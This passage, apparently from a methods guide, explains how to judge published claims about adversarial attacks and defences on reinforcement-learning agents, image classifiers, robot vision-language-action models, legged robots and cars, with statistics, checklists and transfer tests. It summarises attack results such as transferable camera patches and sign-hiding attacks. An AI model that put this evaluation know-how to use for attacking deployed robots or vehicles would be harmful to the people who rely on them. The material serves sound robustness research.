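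Readers can spot this problem if the paper reports the clean return in original units. During training, the PPO agent's best average over 200 rollouts was 122.5, compared with 273.4 for DQN and 286.0 for SAC. Its clean return in the test was probably far lower, because a clean return of 122.5 would make its score of −16.4 with outlier clipping equivalent to an average return of about −2,000. A similar calculation for DQN gives about −130. Dividing by a small clean return exaggerates every change. A gain of 10 points raises the score to 1.5 if the clean return is 20, but only to 1.04 if it is 270.

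Liu and colleagues found a similar effect on Ant, a four-legged robot, where some perturbations of the actions raised the return for most of the training algorithms. They suspected that training had not yet reached the best policies. In both cases, comparing the attack with random perturbations of equal budget would show whether the attack's direction mattered or any disturbance would have helped.

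### An agent with a perfect score

The highway agent trained with PPO scored exactly 1.000 in all 21 combinations of attack and published defence, including those with no defence. It may take the same actions whatever it observes, in which case these scores are not evidence of robustness. Broken attack code is an unlikely explanation, because the same attacks changed the LunarLander PPO agent's scores. Weak attacks alone would not explain the perfect scores either, because outlier clipping changes the observations enough to cut the SAC agent's highway score by about 70%.

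Pairing by seed would probably give a difference of zero for every rollout. This would show that the attacks didn't change the return, but not how they differed or why they failed. The experimenter should count how often each attack changes the agent's action, then replace the observations with zeros. If the return stays the same, the agent doesn't need its observations to do the task, and the task needs to be harder before it can be used to test attacks on them.

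### Defences that do more harm than the attacks

Without a defence, the SAC highway agent did not lose any score under attack. With the adversarial detector, its score fell to between 0.15 and 0.17. On LunarLander, the DQN agent with the detector scored about −2.02 under all three attacks, so the choice of attack hardly mattered. The detector replaces each observation it flags as suspicious with the last one it classified as clean. If it raises many false alarms, the agent acts on old information.

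Running the defence without an attack can expose this. Mohan and colleagues included such runs among the 192 configurations but left them out of their published table. Temporal smoothing, the moving average in the table, nearly halved the highway SAC agent's score, although they describe it in their abstract as consistently strong. Its gain for DQN under FGSM, from 0.793 to 0.805, could be chance.

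The high undefended score of the highway SAC agent needs a separate check because ε limits its attack differently. For agents with continuous actions, such as SAC, ε limits the length of the whole perturbation, while for agents that choose from a list of actions it limits the change to each input value. The highway observation has 25 values, so changing each by ε gives a perturbation of length 5ε, five times the maximum allowed against the SAC agent.

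### When the simpler attack does more damage

FGSM did more damage than PGD to the DQN agent on LunarLander. Carlini and colleagues treat such a result as a warning sign, because a multi-step attack should find a more damaging perturbation than a single-step one. The PGD settings may explain the result. PGD took ten steps of ε/10, so if it starts from the clean observation, an input value changes by the full ε only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step.

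In a closed loop, a correctly configured PGD attack may cause a larger error at each step than the other attack without lowering the return more, because both attacks are myopic. To check PGD's configuration, the experimenter can apply both attacks to the same recorded observations and compare the loss. If PGD produces the smaller loss, its settings need work. If it produces the larger loss, a trained adversary is the better next test.

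### How many runs are enough

If an attack succeeds with probability p in each independent run, the chance that it fails in all n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit of a two-sided 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

| Runs without a success | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 31% |
| 30 | 12% |
| 120 | 3.0% |
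| 370 | 1.0% |

The zero violations in ten stop-sign runs at one setting are therefore compatible with a true rate of 31%. The formula also assumes that the runs vary. If the simulator and the victim have no randomness and every run starts from the same state, ten runs give no more information than one.

### Why time steps are not separate trials

A test with ten rollouts of 1,000 steps has 10,000 time steps, but not 10,000 independent trials. Once an attack has pushed a car off the road, the car is still off the road at the next step, and counting both steps counts one event twice. If any two steps of a rollout have a correlation of ρ, and each rollout has m steps, the effective number of trials is the total number of steps divided by

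$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With ρ = 0.5, the 10,000 steps give about as much information as 20 independent trials. If the attack succeeds on half of the steps, treating them as independent gives a margin of error of 1 percentage point, while the correct margin is about 22 percentage points.

The usual solution is to calculate one score per rollout and treat the rollout as the trial. For a more complicated score, such as the area under the curve, the experimenter can use a *bootstrap*, which involves drawing seeds at random with replacement, keeping each seed's results at all budgets together, recalculating the score, and repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recalculated scores is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

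The claim may require counting each trained agent, rather than each rollout, as one trial. Mohan and colleagues ran 120 rollouts at each budget, but with only one trained agent for each combination of algorithm and task. Their results can show that one DQN agent is more vulnerable than one SAC agent. To compare DQN and SAC as training methods, they would need to train several agents with each.

### A feedback controller inside a network

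A defence may withstand standard attacks only because those attacks ignore it. An *adaptive attack* takes the defence into account. Chen, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-Loop Control*, proposed a defence for image classifiers that shows why this matters. They treat the layers of a network as time steps and add a correction u_t at each layer t:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \theta_t, u_t)$$

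Here x_t is the list of values at layer t, and θ_t are the layer's weights. The feedback loop is entirely inside the network, and the classifier still labels one fixed image at a time, so the tests are open-loop in the same sense as for other attacked systems.

The defence assumes that clean images produce values close to a simpler surface within the space of all possible values, and that attacks push the values away from it. It works in four steps:

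1. Before deployment, learn the surface at several layers from 5,000 clean training images.
2. For a new image, measure how far the values at each layer are from the surface.
3. Adjust the corrections over several rounds to reduce that distance, with a penalty for large corrections.
4. Classify the image with the corrected values.

For a simplified network with linear layers that preserve length, Chen and colleagues prove that the squared error after t layers is

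$$\alpha^{2t}\,\|z_\perp\|^2 + \|z_\parallel\|^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The perturbation has a part z_⊥ that points away from the surface and a part z_∥ that lies along it, and c is the weight of the penalty. With c = 1, five layers reduce z_⊥ to 1/32 of its size, but z_∥ doesn't shrink. The formula therefore suggests that an informed attacker should push along the surface.

### What happened under an adaptive attack

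Chen and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At an ε of 2 brightness levels out of 255, 20-step PGD lowered an ordinary network's accuracy to 0% and the defended network's to 50%. At 8 levels, the defended network's accuracy was 11% at best. Under an earlier attack designed against defences that use such surfaces, accuracy stayed at 78% or more.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, rejected the argument that an attack on the full defence must find a perturbation that stays on the surface at every layer, which would make the attack impractical. The attacker only needs a wrong label, and the network may give one even while the defence is making corrections.

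No trained network was publicly available, so Croce and colleagues trained their own and searched for settings that roughly reproduced the published result. They first ran PGD on the undefended network and tested the perturbed images on the defended one. For the adaptive attack, they used BPDA, which approximates the hard-to-differentiate part of a defence when computing the gradient. At each attack step, they let the defence calculate its corrections, then held these fixed and computed the gradient through the corrected network.

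| Attack at ε = 2/255 | Tested by | Accuracy with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 20-step PGD | Chen and colleagues | 50% |
| 20-step PGD, ignoring the defence | Croce and colleagues | 34.5% |
| 20-step PGD with BPDA | Croce and colleagues | 9.5% |
| 100-step APGD with BPDA | Croce and colleagues | 5.6% |

The drop from 34.5% to 9.5% is the fairest measure of what adaptation added, because the network and the number of steps stayed the same. The last row also changes the search method to APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. Comparing 50% with 5.6% would mix the effect of the attack with differences between the two implementations. The summary table by Croce and colleagues lists 34.5% as the "reported" accuracy, although this figure came from their own reproduction.

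Croce and colleagues tested the defence on only one ordinarily trained network, at one budget. Their result doesn't directly refute the smaller gains that Chen and colleagues reported for networks already trained to resist attacks, such as a rise from 40% to 46% at 8 levels. But there is reason to doubt those gains, since none of the five other defences that Croce and colleagues tested on such networks improved robustness. *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2022), a follow-up, emphasises that the defence needs no advance information about the attack. That is useful in practice, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who knows about the defence.

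### Two more ways to overrate a defence

Some images counted as attacked may be unchanged. Croce and colleagues found that AutoAttack, a popular attack program, returned the original image whenever it failed to fool the network on which it computed the perturbation. Researchers who then tested a defended network on its output were mostly using clean images. One defence appeared to raise accuracy from 53.9% to 60.9%, but when Croce and colleagues used APGD and kept the unsuccessful perturbations too, accuracy was 52.2%, lower than without the defence. Recording the size of every perturbation would reveal this mistake.

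An attack on a victim that acts over time may not account for a defence that uses past observations. In *RoAd-RL*, the attack code receives the observation and the policy but not the defence, so the published scores come from attacks that don't account for it. One defence, a moving average of the last three observations, raised the LunarLander SAC agent's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. Averaging shrinks perturbations of +ε, −ε and +ε to ε/3 but leaves three perturbations of +ε at full size. An attacker who knows about the average can therefore perturb in the same direction for several steps. Until someone tests such an attack, the gain shows only that smoothing helps against an attacker who doesn't expect it.

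### Checklist for a published claim

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers fix the success condition in advance? | Several thresholds or scores, with emphasis on the best |
| How good is the victim without an attack? | Only ratios or percentages, or a score close to random behaviour |
| Does the victim use the input under attack? | The same score under every attack |
| What do random perturbations of equal size, timing and number of attempts do? | No such control, or one with a smaller budget |
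| Do attacked and clean rollouts share seeds? | Small differences between averages of unrelated runs |
| What happens as the budget grows? | One budget only, or a victim that never fails |
| How bad are the worst rollouts? | A mean with no distribution or CVaR |
| What counts as one trial? | Thousands of time steps from a few rollouts |
| How wide is the confidence interval? | "Never failed" after ten runs |
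| Did the attack work as intended? | FGSM beats PGD, or nobody checked the size of the perturbations |
| Is the attacker strong enough for the claim? | Only myopic attacks in a closed-loop test |
| Did the attacker know about the defence? | Perturbations computed on the undefended victim |
| What does the defence do without an attack? | No clean score with the defence switched on |

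## When a result carries over to another system

A steering attack that works in a simulator can fail on a real car because the camera records the attack pattern differently, the car recovers faster than the simulated one, or the attack takes too long to compute. Researchers would call any of these a failure to transfer, but "transfer" covers four questions, and each needs a different experiment.

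| Question | What stays fixed | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same perturbation work on another victim? | The perturbation | Apply it unchanged to a victim that played no part in its design |
| Does the same method work when rerun? | The method, the computing time and the success condition | Compute a new attack on the new victim |
| Does the ranking stay the same? | The set of attacks or defences | Test the whole set on both systems and compare the order |
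| Does a simulated failure occur on a physical machine? | The victim and the attack | Run matched trials on both, including some in which the simulator predicts no failure |

The retrained versions of KataGo resisted some of the known attacks but lost to attackers trained against those versions, so the method of training an attacker against the victim carried over better than the original attacks did.

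### One patch, several robot models

In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack designed on one vision-language-action model carries over to others. Their attacker knows the weights of a public model, OpenVLA, and uses it to design a single square patch that covers 5% of the camera image. The attacker then uses the same patch, unchanged, on other models.

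Most of the design effort goes into moving OpenVLA's internal image features far from their usual values. If a matrix A converts these features approximately into the victim's, a large shift in one model causes a shift in the other:

$$\|\Delta g\|_2 \ge \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|_2 - r$$

Here Δz is the shift in OpenVLA's features, Δg is the shift in the victim's, σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which A can scale a shift, and r limits the change in the part of the victim's features that A doesn't capture. In a test of this assumption, a linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the victim's features. The other roughly 35% is unexplained, and a shift in features need not change what the robot does, so the rollouts are better evidence. The table gives success rates on the simulated LIBERO tasks.

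| Victim | Relation to the attacker's model | No patch | Patch made with simulated images | Patch made with real-robot images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Same model or a close version | 76.5% | 0.5% | 2.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all four suites | Fine-tuned from OpenVLA | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | Fine-tuned from OpenVLA | 97% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
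| π0 | Different design and training data | 92% | 86% | 83.5% |

The patch nearly disables one model related to OpenVLA, but lowers π0's success rate by only 6 to 8.5 percentage points. With simulated images, π0's success rate was 88.5% under the best competing patch, 2.5 points from its result under the new patch. That difference is about one standard error with 400 trials each, so it's unclear which patch transfers better to π0.

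Shared training data seem to matter as well as shared design. Lu and colleagues tested a competing patch, which maximises the error in the robot's predicted movement, against the OpenVLA-OFT model for LIBERO's Long suite. The model succeeded in 3% of trials when they made the patch on a version of OpenVLA trained on that suite, and in 84% when they made it on a version trained on real-robot recordings.

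*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) offers a possible reason. It reports that such patches add robot-like features at the patch's location, and that the patch from Lu and colleagues has a similar effect, although Lu and colleagues say theirs avoids imitating objects. If the first account is right, a patch should transfer best between models that represent the robot's arm in similar ways, but neither study tested this.

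The transfer results also lack a control. Random noise lowered OpenVLA's success only from 76.5% to 71.7%, but there is no equivalent figure for the other victim models. Enlarging the patch to 10% of the image cut OpenVLA-OFT's success to 20.75%, and an unoptimised patch of that size might cause part of that drop.

### Rerunning the method

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained an attacking network in simulation to topple ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Its controller had served in a mission of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition that its team won. The attacker could alter three things:

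- the commanded velocity, by up to 0.5 metres per second in each direction, and the turning rate, by up to 0.5 radians per second
- the robot's estimate of its own orientation, by up to 3°
- the forces on its feet, by up to 15 newtons

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds. Without this kind of limit, trained adversaries tend to jump between extreme values, which real sensor errors rarely do. Toppling the robot in simulation required attacking at least two channels together, and any two were enough.

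Shi and colleagues then trained a new adversary against a different simulated robot, the Unitree A1. Its controller was a program that plans each movement from a model of the robot's physics, rather than a neural network. With the same limits and reward settings, and access to the commands and the orientation estimate, the new adversary toppled the robot. The method therefore carried over to another robot and another kind of controller, but this result does not show whether the first adversary would have toppled the A1.

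A failed rerun is harder to interpret than a successful one because the search may have missed an attack that works. In one comparison, an adversary trained only to minimise the victim's usual reward never made the robot fall, but one rewarded for tilting, shaking and overloading the robot did. On a simpler controller, 1,000 trials of each of four standard push tests caused no falls, but a trained adversary succeeded every time. An experimenter who reran only the wrong objective or the push tests would have wrongly concluded that the controller was robust.

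Fixing one weakness can leave others. Shi and colleagues trained a controller against an adversary that had learned to push it from the left. A second adversary then learned to topple the controller from the right.

### Traffic signs and cars on sale

Manufacturers keep their sign-recognition software private, so an attack prepared on a public network has to transfer to the car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested this transfer on four popular cars. They reproduced three published attacks that make a detector miss a sign, and prepared each on two public detectors. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. They tested each combination three times at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed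 to display the sign when the driver needed it.

The attack failed all three times in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, which both involved hiding a stop sign from the same car, it succeeded all three times. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Three failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 71%, so the result for any one combination is weak evidence, but the pattern across all 30 is much stronger evidence.

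The ranking of the attacks did not carry over either.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Average over six public detectors | Successful combinations on the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 42.6% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 38.9% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 35.7% | 0 of 10 |

The second column reverses the order of the first. FTE had the best published rate but failed on every car. The original papers used different victims, so their figures may depend as much on the victim as on the attack.

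### When the car remembers the sign

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars they tested stored a sign's location. They showed a sign to a stationary car for as little as one second, hid it for up to 60 seconds, then drove past the spot. The car still responded as if the sign were there. A tracker, by contrast, typically drops a missing object within three seconds.

This memory affects two kinds of attack in opposite ways. To hide a sign, the attack must work every time the car has a chance to detect it. To make the car register a false sign, it needs to work only once. If a car first detects signs at distance d, travels at speed v and needs time t to memorise one, it has about m = d/(vt) chances. If the attack works at each with independent probability q, the success rates are

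$$P_{\text{hide}} = q^{m}, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-q)^{m}$$

With q = 0.5 and m = 5, a hiding attack and an appearing attack each work on half of the frames, but the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time overall and the appearing attack 97%. Wang and colleagues use a version in which q varies with distance.

Applying the formula to success rates measured with printed signs lowered RP2's rate from 56.8% to 6.6% on the detector it was designed for. SIB's hiding version did better per frame than its appearing version, but with memory included, hiding succeeded 45.1% of the time and appearing 87.6%. These rates come from a calculation that, like the stop-sign simulation, treats each chance as independent, so the true rates could be quite different.

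Memory probably doesn't explain most of the failed attacks on the cars. All six attacks failed on the one car without memory, and both successful attacks were against a car that had it. Many of the attacks may not have fooled the cars' detectors.

The low test speed could have mattered too. Over the last 30 metres, a car that needs one second to memorise a sign has about 13 chances to do so at 5 mph but only two at 35 mph. An attack with a 90% probability of hiding the sign each time would succeed 25% of the time at 5 mph and 81% at 35 mph. Nobody has tested this prediction on the cars, but attacks that failed at 5 mph might succeed at normal speed.

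### From simulation to a physical machine

Shi and colleagues also tried their attack on a real ANYmal robot walking on flat ground. They altered only the commands and the orientation estimate, because they couldn't reproduce the foot forces accurately. With the orientation error limited to 2°, the attack failed both in simulation and on the real robot. With a limit of 3°, the attack made both the simulated and the real robot lose their balance, and an automatic stop protected the real one before it hit the ground.

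The agreement at 2° makes the result at 3° more convincing, because a simulator that made the robot too fragile might have predicted a fall at both limits. The thresholds for falling in simulation and on the real robot could still differ by up to a degree. The published comparison includes snapshots and joint movements but no failure rates. An error of this size is realistic, since the robot's own estimate was sometimes off by almost 3° on an ordinary indoor floor, although natural errors aren't coordinated with harmful commands.

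Lu and colleagues also tested their patches on a real robot arm, with three tasks and three runs of each, and the arm failed every run. If that means nine runs in total, the true failure rate could still be as low as 66%, and they don't report a failure rate without the patch. They suggest that smoothed movements and mechanical slack make a real robot harder to disrupt. This can't explain the weaker results in the last column of their table, because those trials apparently also took place in the simulator.

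Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) made a more systematic comparison in *Mind the Gap!*. They ran three lane-keeping networks in a 1:16 scale car and in a simulated copy of it, after matching the camera settings and steering angles. The cars' positions on the track differed significantly between the two, even though the steering predictions were statistically indistinguishable.

In 642 simulated runs with altered images, adversarial attacks caused more failures than they did on the small physical car, while ordinary image corruptions caused fewer, so no single correction factor could fix both results. The car had no position sensor. A network trained on simulated images altered to look real estimated its position from camera images, so some of the difference in position may be estimation error.

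### An attack that slows the victim down

Most simulators can pause while the attacker computes a perturbation, but a physical car keeps moving. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, ran attacks on the on-board computer of a small wheeled robot, the Yahboom X3. They ran ten trials per attack, each with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack. The steering figures are average deviations from normal, in the units of the steering command.

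| Attack | Steering deviation | Loss of frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – |
| FGSM | 0.272 | 21.1% |
| PGD | 0.419 | 68.5% |
| Artificial delay only | 0.067 | 75.4% |
| False lane lines from a projector | 0.274 | None |

PGD appears stronger than FGSM, but it also severely slowed the robot's image processing. At 1 metre per second, the robot moves about 3 centimetres between frames at the intended 30 frames per second, but would move about 11 centimetres under PGD. The artificial delay shifted the steering much less than PGD did, so delay alone probably doesn't explain PGD's effect, though the delay and the perturbation could still reinforce each other.

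Each PGD attack started from random noise of up to 1 unit per pixel value, or about 57 of 255 brightness levels. Its ten steps of 0.01 could then move each value by at most 0.1, so most of the perturbation was random. Without testing equally strong random noise, we can't tell whether the optimisation caused the larger steering deviation.

The projected lines are the most relevant to an outside attacker, because the other attacks in the table required access to the robot's software. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure the robot's path, count lane departures, or run a matching simulation. Their results show that attacks can change steering commands on real hardware, but not whether a simulator would have predicted the outcome.

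### What has to match

The scalar example suggests which properties decide whether a closed-loop result carries over. There, a persistent attack pushed the error towards bε/(1 − a), where b (the gain k in that example) is the victim's sensitivity and a is the fraction of an error left after each step. If the system fails once the error passes M, the attack needs a budget of more than

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{M\,(1-a)}{b}$$

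An open-loop test gives a rough estimate of b, but the recovery factor a and the margin M also depend on the machine and its surroundings. If any of the three differs between the simulator and the machine, an attack can succeed on one and fail on the other. This is an inference from a linear model, since none of these studies measured all three quantities on both the simulator and the machine.

The quadruped results fit the model. Further training against an adversary raised the orientation error the controller could withstand from between 2° and 3° to at least 5°, both in simulation and on the real robot, even though the robot's body stayed the same. The surroundings can also change this margin. On simulated stairs, an adversary that received terrain data turned the robot towards an edge before toppling it. A controller that is safe on a flat floor may therefore be unsafe on stairs, but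 nobody has tried this attack on real stairs.

Delay affects a. Suppose an error stays the same unless corrected, and a controller corrects 80% of the error it reads at each step. With no delay, 20% of the error remains after one step. If the reading is one step old, the error oscillates and shrinks by only about 11% per step. If the reading is two steps old, the oscillations grow until the system fails, even without an attack. An experimenter therefore needs to match the delay and control rate before comparing attacks. The slow PGD attack shows how much they can differ, but no study here held the perturbation fixed and varied only the delay.

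Memory and filtering determine how many bad inputs the attacker needs, and in what order. The stop-sign simulation showed that a tracker can tolerate scattered missed detections, and the commercial cars have a much longer memory than that tracker. The experiment with hidden signs tested the cars' memory directly, but the effect of that memory on attack success has so far only been calculated. The same is true of any protection that smoothed movements give a robot arm.

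A result also carries over only if the attacker has the same access and timing on both systems. Shi and colleagues' adversary reads the controller's inputs and changes values inside its software every 0.02 seconds. Their test on the real robot reproduced that access, except for the foot forces. Someone standing near the robot wouldn't have this access, so the success on hardware is weak evidence about attacks from outside. An attacker using a patch only has to place it in the camera's view, but the patch must work under whatever lighting and viewing angles occur.

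For a result to carry over, the victim also has to reach similar states in both systems. In Stocco and colleagues' comparison, the simulated and physical small cars made similar steering predictions but followed different paths, so they would have faced an attack from different positions. The resulting differences in the images they received could help explain why adversarial attacks did less damage to the physical car, though the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

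### Moving a steering attack to a small car

Suppose an attack adds a fixed pattern to a simulated car's camera images, and the simulator predicts that the car will leave its track in 80% of runs. The physical car is a 1:16 scale model that travels at 1 metre per second and processes 20 images per second. Its track is 60 centimetres wide, and a run counts as a failure if the car's centre moves more than 30 centimetres from the middle of the track within eight seconds.

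The first thing to measure is how the car drives and recovers without an attack. An overhead camera can record the car's position, so there is no need to estimate it from the car's own images.

| Step | Measurement | Result that stops the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Normal driving | Failures in 30 clean runs, actual steering angles, and the delay from image to wheel movement | More than one failure, or angles or delays that don't match the simulator |
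| 2. Recovery | Distance from the middle two seconds after starting 10 cm off-centre | Clearly faster or slower recovery than in the simulator |
| 3. Recorded images | Steering change when the pattern is added to the car's own images | No larger change than random noise of equal size causes |
| 4. Computing load | Frame rate and path while the attack code runs but the network receives clean images | Any clear change from normal driving |
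| 5. Driving under attack | Failures with the pattern, with equal noise and with clean images, in random order from the same starting positions | The operator can't stop the car reliably |

The second step can change the prediction before the car faces any attack. If the pattern pushes the car 1 centimetre sideways per image and 97% of an existing error remains after each image, the error approaches 33 centimetres and the car leaves the track. If 96% remains, it approaches 25 centimetres and the car stays on. In the recovery test, these two cars would be about 3 and 2 centimetres from the middle after two seconds. A real car also has a heading and a turning radius, so this calculation is only a screening test. If the real car's recovery differs from the simulator's, the experimenter should correct the simulator and recalculate the prediction before going on.

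The fifth step should include a weaker pattern that the simulator predicts will be harmless, as in the quadruped test at 2°. If the car leaves the track with both patterns, the simulator has underestimated the danger, even though its prediction for the stronger one was correct.

Rejecting the simulator's prediction takes far fewer runs than showing that the car is safe. If the true failure rate were 80%, five attacked runs without a failure would occur only 0.03% of the time. But five such runs are compatible with a failure rate of 52%.

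What a negative result means depends on where the attack failed. If the pattern doesn't change the steering on the car's own images, this perturbation hasn't transferred, but the method may work when rerun on those images. If the steering changes but the car stays on the track, the car is recovering from the error, and a higher speed or a narrower track could reverse the result. If a pattern recomputed for the car also fails at larger budgets, that is better evidence that the car resists fixed patterns. An adversary that reads the car's position and chooses a new perturbation for each image might still push it off the track.
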